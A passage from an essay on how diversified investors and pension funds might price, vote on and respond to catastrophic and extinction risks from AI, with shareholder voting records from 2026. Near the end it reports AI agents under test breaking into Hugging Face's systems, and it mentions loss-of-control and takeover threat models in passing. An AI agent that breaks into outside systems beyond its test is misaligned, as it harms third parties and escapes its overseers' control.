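One reply is that a fund should look after its beneficiaries' welfare as well as their wealth. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare rather than market value. Milton Friedman had argued that a company should make money and let its shareholders give to causes they care about. Hart and Zingales answered that this works only if shareholders can undo the damage a company does as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. No donation could undo 100 million deaths, so their argument applies well to an AI disaster. They proposed letting shareholders vote on the broad direction of company policy.

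Counting welfare as well as wealth could matter a great deal to a small saver. Someone with $100,000 in a whole-market fund gains about $16 from the illustrative safety measure. If the risk of death is spread evenly over the world's population, the measure also cuts this person's chance of dying in the disaster by about 1.2 in 100,000. That reduction is worth another $12 at $1 million per death, or about $120 at $10 million, which is closer to the values American government agencies use. Someone with $10,000 saved gains only $1.60 in wealth but the same increase in safety. Counting welfare therefore matters most for people who own the least, because their portfolios reflect the smallest share of what they stand to gain.

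The law gives funds limited room to do this. In 2021 the law firm Freshfields reviewed the rules in 11 jurisdictions for a group that included the United Nations-backed Principles for Responsible Investment. It found that when pursuing better social and environmental outcomes helps investors meet their financial goals, they can generally do so and may sometimes have to consider it. They have much less freedom to pursue such outcomes for their own sake. A trustee could justify trying to prevent the illustrative pandemic because it would cost the fund money, but could not give that reason for trying to prevent a loss of control that raises the fund's value.

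Judging a fund by its members' welfare also raises practical problems. A trustee can check a fund's return every year but has no comparable measure of welfare, and a manager could use welfare to excuse poor results or promote personal causes. Members also disagree, including about AI. If they vote in proportion to their savings, the richest will have the most say, although the poorest may have the most to gain.

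Welfare can also count in favour of faster AI, because it includes the years of life gained from new drugs as well as those lost to a pandemic. A fund that counted both could be more or less cautious, depending on what its members expect from AI.

Counting beneficiaries' welfare also leaves out most people outside the fund. A British pension fund that protected its members' lives would still have no reason to count deaths in India unless its members cared about them. Hart and Zingales assume that many shareholders care about other people. Investors showed some of this concern when they pressed drug companies over COVID-19 in 2020 (described in a later section), but their votes rarely reveal how much money they would give up to help others.

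### What to measure

The most useful number would be the lasting fall in profits after each kind of AI disaster. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already estimates losses from a failed AI boom and from extreme weather, and could do the same for an AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on the power grid. It would need to separate the first year's fall in share prices from the fall that remains five or ten years later, and report the portfolio's loss alongside the number of deaths and the losses of unlisted businesses. It should also state how much government support it assumes, since the 2020 recovery might have been far slower without that support.

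Researchers could get some evidence from real AI incidents by recording how the whole stock market, including the companies that gain, responds to each serious one and whether the response lasts. Shen's method could cover failures of AI systems once newspapers have reported enough of them.

Pension funds could also ask their members how much retirement income they would give up for a stated reduction in the risk of a disaster that kills 1% of the world's population. The survey should also ask the same people how much they would give up to get AI's medical benefits sooner. If most members would give up income for greater safety, trustees would have better grounds for doing more about the risk than the portfolio alone justifies. For a gradual loss of control, the figure to track is the split of income between wages and profits. If profits keep rising while wages fall, the value of a pension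 fund will become a worse measure of how its members are doing.

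## Whether human extinction can be diversified away or priced

The calculations so far assume that people, companies and stock markets survive the disaster, but human extinction would leave nobody to own shares. According to Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes two ways advanced AI might cause extinction. Someone could use AI to engineer a virus that kills everyone, or a superintelligent system could wipe people out itself, perhaps without malice.

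An investor who takes extinction risk seriously might try to escape the loss by holding many different assets, ask whether share prices already allow for it, or vote against the companies that create the risk. Extinction risk has almost no bearing on which shares to buy, and some analysts have concluded that investors can ignore it. It can still be a good reason to vote against those companies.

### Five developers with a 1% risk each

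Suppose that five AI developers each have a 1% chance of going bankrupt, and that the bankruptcies are independent. An investor with everything in one developer has a 1% chance of losing it all. An investor who splits the money evenly among the five loses it all only if all five go bankrupt, a chance of one in ten billion.

Now suppose instead that each of the five developers has an independent 1% chance of ending humanity. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% risk of extinction. An investor who owns all five developers faces that risk, and so does someone who owns only the most careful one, only farmland, or nothing. Diversification works because a loss on one holding leaves the others intact, but extinction would wipe out every holding at once.

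A sixth developer with the same risk would raise the total to 5.9%, whether or not any fund could buy its shares. If the developers all relied on the same flawed technique, they would tend to fail together, and the total would be closer to 1%. Investors cannot change these figures by moving their money around, but if one of the five developers halved its own risk, the total would fall to 4.4% for everybody.

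### Why the risk hardly affects what to buy

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a rumour spread on Wall Street that the Soviet Union had launched its rockets. Art Cashin, then an 18-year-old beginner, tried to sell and failed. In *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017), he recalls an older trader telling him that he should have bought, "Cause if you're wrong, the trade will never clear. We'll all be dead."

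BCA Research, a Canadian firm that advises investors, made a similar argument after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its chief global strategist, Peter Berezin, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war at 10% over the following year and still recommended shares, according to Business Insider's *A financial-research firm says there is a 10% chance of nuclear apocalypse* (2022). The firm argued that if a missile is on its way, "the size and composition of your portfolio becomes irrelevant", so from a purely financial perspective investors should "largely ignore existential risk". IO&C's *Why investors should stop worrying (and learn to love the bomb)* quotes both passages.

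A little algebra shows how far this is right. Let p be the probability of extinction, E the value the investor places on that outcome, and S the value the investor expects from a portfolio if people survive. The portfolio is then worth

(1 − p) × S + p × E.

If the chance of extinction, p, and the value assigned to extinction, E, are the same whatever the investor owns, then p × E adds the same amount to every portfolio. Multiplying S, a portfolio's average value if people survive, by 1 − p shrinks all portfolios in the same proportion, so the one with the highest S ranks first at any p below 100%. For example, suppose $100 in shares would grow to $108 on average if people survive, and $100 in cash would grow to $103. With a 10% chance of extinction and E set at zero, the shares are worth $97.20 and the cash $92.70. The gap narrows from $5 to $4.50, but shares remain the better choice.

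The result holds only if the disaster kills everyone. IO&C objects that in models of an all-out nuclear war, many parts of the world stay habitable, and survivors would care a great deal about what they owned. The calculations in the previous sections apply to an AI disaster that kills 1% of people.

It also guides investors on what to hold but not on how much to save. Someone who expects to die soon may prefer to spend the money now. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) cites a study by Raschky and Wang, which found that birth rates rose in American states closer to Cuba nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. This fits the idea that people in danger care less about the future.

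The last condition is that the risk of extinction lowers the probability of all other outcomes evenly. *Hedging the Singularity*, by Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, models a case where this condition fails. AI agents generated most of the paper, and Chen lists some of its mistakes, so its numbers are best read as illustrations. The paper's investors hold AI shares as insurance against a sudden leap in AI. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never kills anyone, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If one leap in five causes extinction, the figures drop to 20.5 and 12.

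A 0.2% yearly chance of extinction cuts the price of AI shares by 23% and of other shares by 10%. AI shares fall further because their value as insurance depends on somebody surviving to collect, and each added chance of extinction replaces an outcome in which they would have done well. An investor with these beliefs has a reason to hold fewer AI shares, but someone who thinks powerful AI makes both extinction and a boom more likely could reasonably hold more.

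### What extinction risk should do to prices

The advice to ignore the risk takes share prices as given. In a reply to BCA, the economist Willem Buiter (2022) accepts that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse, but argues that a share's fair price should reflect the risk of one, because it would end the dividends. If investors underestimate the danger, shares are overpriced and could fall when investors recognise it, even without a war. Buiter's full column, reprinted in the Daily Maverick, makes the same point about government bonds, since even the safest borrower would default if the state disappeared.

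The share-price formula from the previous section needs only one extra term:

price = dividend ÷ (r + h − g).

Here r is the yearly return investors would demand if there were no extinction risk, g is the growth rate of dividends, and h is the hazard, the yearly chance that humanity ends and dividends stop. With r at 7% and g at 3% as before, a hazard of 0.5% a year lowers the price from 25 to 22.2 times the dividend, an 11% fall. If investors suddenly recognised such a hazard, shareholders in the illustrative $130 trillion market would lose about $14 trillion.

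A one-off danger is simpler to price. Berezin's 10% chance of a civilisation-ending war within the year should lower a share's fair price by about 10%. He has also put roughly even odds on AI wiping out humanity by 2050, according to Benzinga's *An Era Of Massive Growth Or Extinction?*. Over 27 years, that is about 2.5% a year, and the formula then gives a price of about 15 times the dividend, nearly 40% below the price with no hazard. An investor who believed this could still buy shares, reasoning that every other investment is equally exposed, but would find today's prices hard to justify.

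Interest rates complicate the formula because fear of extinction also affects saving. People who doubt that they will be alive in thirty years have less reason to lend money for thirty years, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. A 0.5% annual hazard should add about half a point to the yield on long-term bonds, the yearly return from holding them to the end. A thirty-year bond with a single payment at the end would lose about 14% of its price. An analyst who starts from the higher yield has already counted the hazard and should not add it again.

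Investors cannot infer the hazard from the share price alone, because other changes in interest rates could hide it. If savers bought bonds for safety and pushed r down by half a point, the share price would return to 25 times the dividend. Faster growth from AI would raise g, but also r, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. If both rose by a point, the price would not change.

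### What bond and share prices have shown

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks for signs of AI-driven growth or extinction in real (after-inflation) interest rates, because the prospect of either should raise long-term rates. Their earlier forum post noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets have badly underestimated how soon it will arrive.

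The interest-rate test cannot distinguish an expected boom from expected extinction, and high rates could have other causes. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that compete for wealth because the richest will control most of the AI that replaces workers. This competition raises interest rates substantially before the AI arrives, even though the model includes no fear of extinction.

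Low interest rates are also ambiguous, because rates can be low even when investors expect AI to change the economy enormously. In a later model by the same economist, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

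In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measured US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases made investors more afraid of extinction, or more confident of a boom, yields should have risen. Instead, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields changed little around the other 13.

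The pattern is fairly strong for a sample of 30. Using a window of 15 trading days either side of each release, Andrews and Farboodi find a fall that is unlikely to be due to chance, even after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 days either side, the result for all releases together is no longer statistically significant. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as usual.

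Read literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over the 30 releases. Investors would have had to put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more at the start, and by the formula above, shares would then have sold for less than 15 times their dividends, which seems unlikely. Lower expectations of consumption growth could also explain the fall in yields, but that would mean good news about AI made investors more pessimistic about the economy.

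Andrews and Farboodi test whether changing fears of extinction could be the whole explanation by comparing two bonds that pay out on the same date, one ordinary and one protected against inflation. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not change the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, ordinary bonds with maturities of about nine years or longer gained value relative to the protected ones. Something else must have changed as well, perhaps expectations of inflation.

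Yields may also have fallen because AI profits go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, or because faster growth makes the US government's debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default barely moved. Daniel Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), calls the falling yields a puzzle. Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Extra fear of models that nobody can recall would raise yields, but so would a belief that free models speed up growth.

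The Cuban missile crisis is the closest thing to a direct test of whether markets respond to a threat of annihilation. Burdekin and Siklos find a clear break in American share prices on 23 October 1962, the day after President Kennedy told the public about the missiles, though the market had fallen more on other days earlier that year. It fell by about 7% over the whole crisis, but had recovered most of that by the time the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down. If investors had feared only annihilation, a 7% fall would imply that they put its probability at about 7%. They presumably also feared a smaller war, so the implied probability of annihilation would be lower.

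Burdekin and Siklos suggest that investors thought a nuclear exchange very unlikely, or had grown used to the idea after years of nuclear tests. They also doubt that markets can price something so final. Share prices in France and Poland fell by less than 25% from their peaks in 1940, when both countries faced the end of their independence. A small fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence that a danger is small.

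### When the owner's vote changes the probability

BCA's conclusion depends on the investor having no influence over p, but a vote for a safety measure may change it. In (1 − p) × S + p × E, lowering p by d adds d × (S − E) to the total. The value of extinction, which did not affect the choice between shares and cash, therefore matters a great deal here.

An owner who counts only money can set E at zero. In the illustrative market, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $130 billion to shareholders as a whole, five times the $26 billion that the same cut is worth for the disaster that destroys 20% of the market's value. An investor who holds only the $3 trillion developer would gain $3 billion, so they should oppose the measure if it costs $5 billion. The diversified owner should support it at that cost as long as it lowers the probability by at least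 about 1 in 26,000. But diversified owners' votes may change nothing at developers whose founders hold the deciding votes.

By the same arithmetic, an owner is somewhat more willing to accept a slowdown when the risk is extinction. A six-month delay that costs listed companies $330 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the disaster that destroys 20% of market value.

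An institution that judges itself by its results would not see any gain from reducing extinction risk. Trustees read a fund's returns, and managers collect their fees, only in futures where people survive. Suppose a developer takes a gamble that has a 5% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises all share prices by 10%. If people survive, every annual report will show the 10% gain, and a manager who voted against the gamble will look foolish. The advice to ignore existential risk "from a purely financial perspective" amounts to judging investments only by the outcomes in which people survive.

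Even if E is zero, the owner should vote in favour of the gamble, because expected wealth is 0.95 × 1.10, or 1.045 times what it was. A planner who cared about people's lives would often refuse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a social planner would accept in return for faster growth. If extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If it loses value slowly, the planner accepts much more risk, and the faster the growth, the more the planner accepts.

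Ordinary measures of risk aversion cannot settle what E should be, because they describe how much worse off people feel when they become poorer, not when they die. If extinction is treated as zero wealth, the relative risk aversion of 3 used earlier makes it infinitely bad, so an owner would reject any chance of it at any price. One extension in *Hedging the Singularity* makes the opposite error. It scores extinction at zero and every surviving household below zero, which makes extinction look better than survival. Chen's preface says that consumption after extinction is better left undefined, and that a result in that extension fails when the model includes extinction risk.

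A high risk of extinction can also weaken the incentive to reduce it. Tan cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as the danger grows and invest less in projects that would lower it. The incentive also shrinks under the price formula. If other causes already create a hazard of 0.5% a year, the illustrative market is worth about $116 trillion, and removing a further 0.1-percentage-point risk is worth $116 billion instead of $130 billion.

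Owners' votes matter more here because liability law is weaker than usual. No court could collect damages after an extinction. Tan argues that liability can still deter a careless release, since a developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would kill everyone or leave survivors able to sue. The threat depends entirely on the chance that someone survives to sue, and limited liability caps the penalty at the value of the company.

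### What society should spend, and what a portfolio would

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values the lives at stake at around $10 million each, the figure American policymakers use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones calculates that if the danger lies within the next twenty years, spending 5% of GDP every year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

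These figures leave out people not yet born. Even without counting them, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios that Jones models. The results vary widely with the assumptions. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a summary of the paper in the newsletter Klement on Investing, gives 5.9% of GDP a year if the spending removes only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also value their children's and grandchildren's lives.

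A portfolio calculation gives much smaller numbers. Someone with $100,000 in a whole-market fund would give up $1,000 of it to remove a 1% risk of losing everything, a hundredth of Jones's figure for the same person's life. Someone with $10,000 saved would give up $100. All the world's shareholders together would pay at most $1.3 trillion, once. Jones thinks the United States alone could be justified in spending more than that in a single year, since 5% of its output of around $30 trillion is $1.5 trillion.

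An investor loses everything in an extinction, but the portfolio loss is a small part of the harm. At the $1 million per death assumed for the illustrative disaster, the deaths of 8.3 billion people are a loss of $8,300 trillion. Shareholders' loss of $130 trillion is about 1.5% of the total, compared with about a fifth in the illustrative disaster, which kills 100 million people. The share is smaller because extinction kills 83 times as many people, while the portfolio loss is only five times as large, at 100% of the market instead of 20%. At $10 million per death, the portfolio loss is less than 0.2% of the total.

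Wider ownership cannot make up the difference, because even an investor who owned every listed share in the world would have only $130 trillion at stake. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $8.4 trillion to people alive today and $130 billion to their portfolios. On financial grounds, shareholders would vote against a measure that costs between these two amounts, although they would want it as people who might die. A fund that gave weight to its beneficiaries' lives as well as their savings would support many of these measures. One example is the six-month delay that costs $330 billion, though the financial calculation would also support the delay if it lowered the probability by at least a quarter of a percentage point.

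## What index funds and pension funds have done about AI so far

Most large American investors had done little in public about AI by the summer of 2026, while several British and European ones had done more. Nearly all of this activity concerned harms such as misuse of data, job losses and energy use, rather than catastrophe.

### Voting policies

An institution's voting policy states when it will oppose a company's directors and which shareholder proposals it will support. In February 2026, Majority Action found no explicit mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds. That may have changed for some of them, since Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Policy Updates from Key Investors* (2026) listed AI governance among its topics in May.

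The Big Three's policies for 2026 leave little room for costly AI measures. BlackRock and Vanguard now put more weight on financial materiality, or whether an issue affects the company's own finances (Cooley, *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines*, 2026). BlackRock added a statement that it generally supports the recommendations of boards and management (Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues, *BlackRock Investment Stewardship’s Updated Guidelines*). Vanguard emphasises that its role is not to dictate strategy or day-to-day management (Georgeson, *2026 Vanguard US Policy Updates*). State Street does not support proposals on subjects that the company has not judged material, or proposals that appear to impose changes in strategy or operations, such as phasing out a product (wording reproduced in Society for Corporate Governance, 2026).

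The illustrative $5 billion safety measure would fail a materiality test, because nearly all of its benefit would go to other companies. State Street's rule would probably also exclude a request for six more months of testing before a release, because that would change the company's operations. A request for a report on safety tests would have a better chance if the company accepts that the subject is material.

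Two smaller pension funds, San Francisco's and Vermont's, were the first US public funds to include AI in their policies. Both expect companies to disclose how the board oversees AI and how directors keep up with it. San Francisco's fund will generally not vote on the basis of a company's AI oversight unless there has been a material incident. If poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, the fund may vote against the directors responsible. Vermont's fund also considers such votes after shareholders have been harmed, and decides case by case. Neither rule would apply if a developer's system damaged hospitals and banks but the developer's share price did not fall, and neither gives the fund a reason to vote against directors before an accident.

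Railpen, which manages over £34 billion for more than 350,000 members of British railway pension schemes, has a voting policy that also lists harms outside the company, including discrimination, misinformation, emissions and job losses. It will consider supporting shareholder proposals on AI. It will also consider voting against the responsible director where it finds both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance, so a director could lose its vote over harm to the public even if shareholders have lost nothing.

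Railpen also calls itself a universal owner in *Achieving effective AI governance*, a guide for other investors that it wrote with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. The guide argues that better practice at one fund will not be enough because AI's risks extend across the whole system, and it encourages investors to consider lobbying for regulation. But it covers only short- and medium-term risks, because Railpen considers the long-term ones "virtually unknown", though it promises to monitor longer-term developments. So although Railpen accepts the universal-owner argument, it has put off applying it to the largest potential losses.

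Majority Action says British and European investors are ahead partly because of the law. Their duties to savers more explicitly include environmental and social concerns, and the European Union's AI Act has made AI governance a matter of legal compliance.

### What investors ask companies to do

In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British manager L&G both published what they expect of companies on AI. Both expect the most from companies that make or own AI systems, and both hold the board accountable. L&G wants each company to name a board member or committee responsible for AI risk, train the board on it at least once a year, and consider outside assessments of high-risk systems.

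The Norwegian fund's expectations come closest to what a universal owner worried about a disaster would ask for. The fund wants companies to evaluate in advance what would happen if a system failed, and to put additional controls on systems that could do particularly severe harm to people, society or business. It also wants effective human oversight, with independent verification and regular audits. The fund has not published a similar failure analysis for its own portfolio. Its published stress tests, described earlier, include a failed AI boom but no AI accident.

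Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common Asset Management and Candriam lead the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical Artificial Intelligence, whose members are mostly European asset managers. Since 2022 it has pressed the world's largest technology companies to consider human rights in their use of AI. It asks them to publish ethical principles, show how they apply them to particular products, explain who oversees AI, and assess its effects on human rights.

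Other investors have concentrated on jobs and energy. The California State Teachers' Retirement System spoke to 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on workers in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. It also raised the delayed closure of coal plants, which utilities are keeping open partly to supply data centres. Connecticut's pension funds are asking companies how AI is changing jobs. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, lists AI safety in high-risk uses among its themes, but it focuses more on makers of application software than on frontier developers. It says smaller companies give investors better access to executives and make the products that shape how most people use AI. This approach is sensible for influencing everyday uses, but it would do little about a dangerous model built by one of the largest developers.

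Investors have also been quiet in discussions between governments. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, found the investment community largely absent from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. They do not think investors are unconcerned. In a poll at the organisation's anniversary event in London, 66% of respondents rated AI's potential to cause losses over the next five years as at least as great as climate change's. People who attend such an event are more worried about these risks than most investors, so the poll is weak evidence of what the institutions that cast most shareholder votes think.

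### The 2026 votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Average support for AI proposals at these three companies was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, which researches ballots for investors and recommends how to vote. Its article gives the results of seven of the 2026 proposals, and Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, gives three more. The ten results average 7.6%, which matches Glass Lewis' figure.

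Founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, which lowers the reported support for proposals. The last column estimates independent support, which excludes the founders' shares. The estimate assumes that the founders opposed every proposal and that all other shares voted. If some of those other shares did not vote, independent support was higher.

| Subject | Company | Reported support | Independent support, at least |
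|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI and data centres on emissions targets | Amazon | 18.4% | not adjusted |
| The same | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| The same | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Use of outside data to build AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| The same | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 20% |
| Government surveillance and censorship | Alphabet | 6% | 13% |
| Making the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |
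| Water use | Alphabet | 1.5% | 3% |
| Workers' advisory council on AI | Amazon | 0.001% | not adjusted |

Four of the ten proposals were about energy, emissions or water, and two were about data. There was one each on misinformation, government use, board oversight and jobs. Judging by their subjects, none was about people losing control of AI systems or someone using AI to cause mass deaths. The proposal on surveillance came closest, since it dealt with deliberate misuse by powerful customers.

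Average support fell from 2025 to 2026 because some of the new proposals were unpopular, so the fall probably does not mean that investors cared less about AI. Repeated proposals did about as well as before. Support for the three on emissions averaged 10.9%, against 10.5% a year earlier, and support for the data proposals moved by no more than 0.3 points. The workers' council proposal, which received 0.001%, was probably raised from the floor of the meeting, after most shareholders had already voted by proxy. Without it and the water proposal, the 2026 average would be 9.3%.

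The larger fall, from 2024 to 2025, coincided with a change at Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the other main proxy adviser. ISS recommended voting for 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024 and 10% in 2025. In 2026 it backed the two data proposals, which came from a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, and opposed the Alphabet proposals on surveillance, misinformation and board oversight. The data proposals had the highest independent support in the table. The ISS recommendation may have helped, and so may the subject, which worries both left and right.

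Shareholders voted on a few proposals elsewhere. At Digital Realty, a data-centre company, 22.5% supported a report on water risks, up from 10.4% in 2025. Shopify's shareholders rejected a Canadian shareholder group's request for an AI policy, made on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. The board replied that its contracts and terms of service already set clear limits on AI (Deschamps, 2026, *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy*). Other proposals dealt with AI's effect on Walmart's workforce and the cost of data centres at Southern Company, a utility. According to Majority Action, shareholders across the US market voted on 18 AI proposals in 2025, of which eight received more than 20% of the independent vote and five more than 30%.

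Some requests never reached the ballot. After the US securities regulator largely stopped ruling on whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals, Amazon left out seven of the 13 it received for 2026, including a new one on responsible AI. SOC Investment Group, a coalition of unions, urged shareholders to vote against three members and one former member of the board committee responsible. All four received at least 90% of the votes.

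### How the Big Three voted

BlackRock supported one of the 318 environmental and social shareholder proposals it voted on worldwide in the year to June 2026, according to its *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). Eight of the ten AI proposals in the table were plainly environmental or social, so BlackRock supported at most one of them under its main policy. Clients who choose their own voting policy, and who hold $923 billion of index shares, vote separately. So do funds with explicit climate goals, which might have backed the emissions proposals. BlackRock supported over 40% of environmental and social proposals in the 2021 season and about 21% in 2022, according to ESG Dive. In 2025 it supported seven of 358, or about 2%.

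Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it evaluated at US companies in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It therefore backed none of that year's proposals on AI's emissions or use of data. State Street's policy suggests a similar stance, though a policy is weaker evidence than a vote. The pattern extends beyond the Big Three. Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* found that, among 50 American managers, the ten largest supported management more often than the other 40.

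BlackRock does oppose companies on other subjects. In the same year it withheld support from directors at 1,819 companies over concerns about board independence, and backed 87 of 664 shareholder proposals on governance. Its team of more than 60 people met about 2,000 companies. BlackRock sorts these meetings under five priorities, none of which is AI, so its figures do not show how often it raised AI. The foreword to its voting report mentions AI as a source of opportunities for innovation and growth.

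Some managers are now using AI to decide how to vote. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have announced that they are replacing proxy advisers with internal AI systems. Majority Action warns that a system trained on past votes and standard financial measures may handle risks to the whole portfolio poorly. A system trained on the largest managers' recent votes would probably oppose nearly every environmental or social proposal.

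### The Alphabet proposal on government use of AI

The best-documented AI vote took place at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026. Proposal 11 was a request for a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's governance could lead its products to facilitate "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting in contexts of governmental overreach", and on how to reduce the risk. Its main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) described the campaign just before the vote.

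More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, backed the proposal. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares directly, or 0.05% of the company. After Alphabet opposed the report, they wrote to ask for a meeting. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its cloud and AI tools, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. Their concerns had grown since 2025, when Google replaced a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance with a general commitment to develop AI responsibly.

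Norges Bank Investment Management then announced that it would vote for the report, against the wishes of Alphabet's management. The campaigners still did not expect to win. They received 6% of the vote, or at least 13% excluding the founders' shares. Nearly all of their votes came from investors outside the coalition.

The Norwegian fund and BlackRock's index funds hold similar portfolios, so if BlackRock opposed the report, as its record suggests, its holdings were not the reason. Sceptics would point to its fees, but Norwegians may care more about human rights abroad. The report was also too cheap for either investor's position on it to show whether that investor would accept a large cost at one company to protect the others it owns.

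The arguments investors gave Nolan were about Alphabet itself. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim faith-based investor in the coalition, feared the company would struggle to hire talented people because many students had pledged not to work there until it changed course. Nobody quoted in the article argued that misuse of Google's AI would damage investors' other holdings. But as Condon found with oil companies, investors tend to choose reasons that a board can accept, so they may also have had those holdings in mind.

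### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The attack was a small example of the externality central to the universal-owner argument, because one developer's experiment harmed another company.

Investors had few formal ways to respond, because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had held their annual meetings weeks earlier and OpenAI has no public shareholders. Any pressure that autumn would have come through private meetings, advice or public statements.

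Hymans Robertson's *Recent AI developments* is an example of the advice pension schemes were getting. The British consultancy called systemic risk the key issue for investors, because failures of increasingly autonomous systems could spread to infrastructure, financial markets and company operations. It said the attack occurred in a controlled research setting, which understates it, since Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. It advised schemes to make time for AI training, question their asset managers, run scenario analyses and monitor the risk.

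The same article discussed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that companies were building powerful systems faster than they could reliably control them. Hymans Robertson told investors that such worries could lead to regulation and slower deployment, which might reduce AI companies' profits. It added that scheme members might become more vocal, which could make stewardship on AI a higher priority. Both points concern reactions to the danger, but a universal owner would also want to estimate how much the danger itself could cost the fund. Scenario analysis would help with this if schemes included an AI accident in it.

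### Proposals for 2027

On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group announced that it had filed proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Each asks the company to report the return on its AI spending. According to SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, none of the companies has disclosed how much revenue its AI products earn, or how much they would need to earn to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

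SOC Investment Group acknowledges that the leading AI companies see significant and "perhaps existential" risks, but its campaigns in 2026 were about the risks to buyers of AI shares. It urged pension funds to be cautious about the SpaceX and Anthropic listings, and asked Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan to postpone Anthropic's listing. It also called for significant changes to Nvidia's board.

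Reports on returns would mainly help investors judge whether AI shares are overpriced. They could also help show how much of AI's value to these companies would survive slower development. If they showed poor returns, shareholders might press for less spending on data centres, which could slow AI development whatever their motive.

Other investors may have filed proposals on safety. Alphabet published its 2026 ballot in late April, so it will probably publish the full list for 2027 in the spring.

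### Indifference or poor proposals

Low support for AI proposals could mean that investors do not care about the risks, or that they dislike the particular requests. Glass Lewis favours the second explanation, arguing that investors override boards only when a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. The vote on Alphabet's audit committee fits this explanation, since investors may have worried that audit committees already have too much to do.

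Results on other subjects also suggest that wording matters. Westcott reports that the 2026 climate proposals backed by ISS generally made less explicit requests, such as asking a company simply to disclose its emissions. One of them, at the homebuilder NVR, received 47.1% support. Proposals on AI may also look weaker than they are because the best ones never reach a vote. Sponsors withdrew about a quarter of environmental and social proposals in 2026, often after the company made a concession.

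Even better-worded proposals would face strong resistance from the largest managers, however. BlackRock rejected 317 proposals in a year, explaining that many were overreaching, lacked economic merit or duplicated what companies already did. For example, it opposed a proposal for a report on how the retailer Lowe's shares customers' data with third parties because Lowe's already had policies on the subject. By that standard, an AI developer with a published safety policy could defeat most requests for a report, however well drafted.

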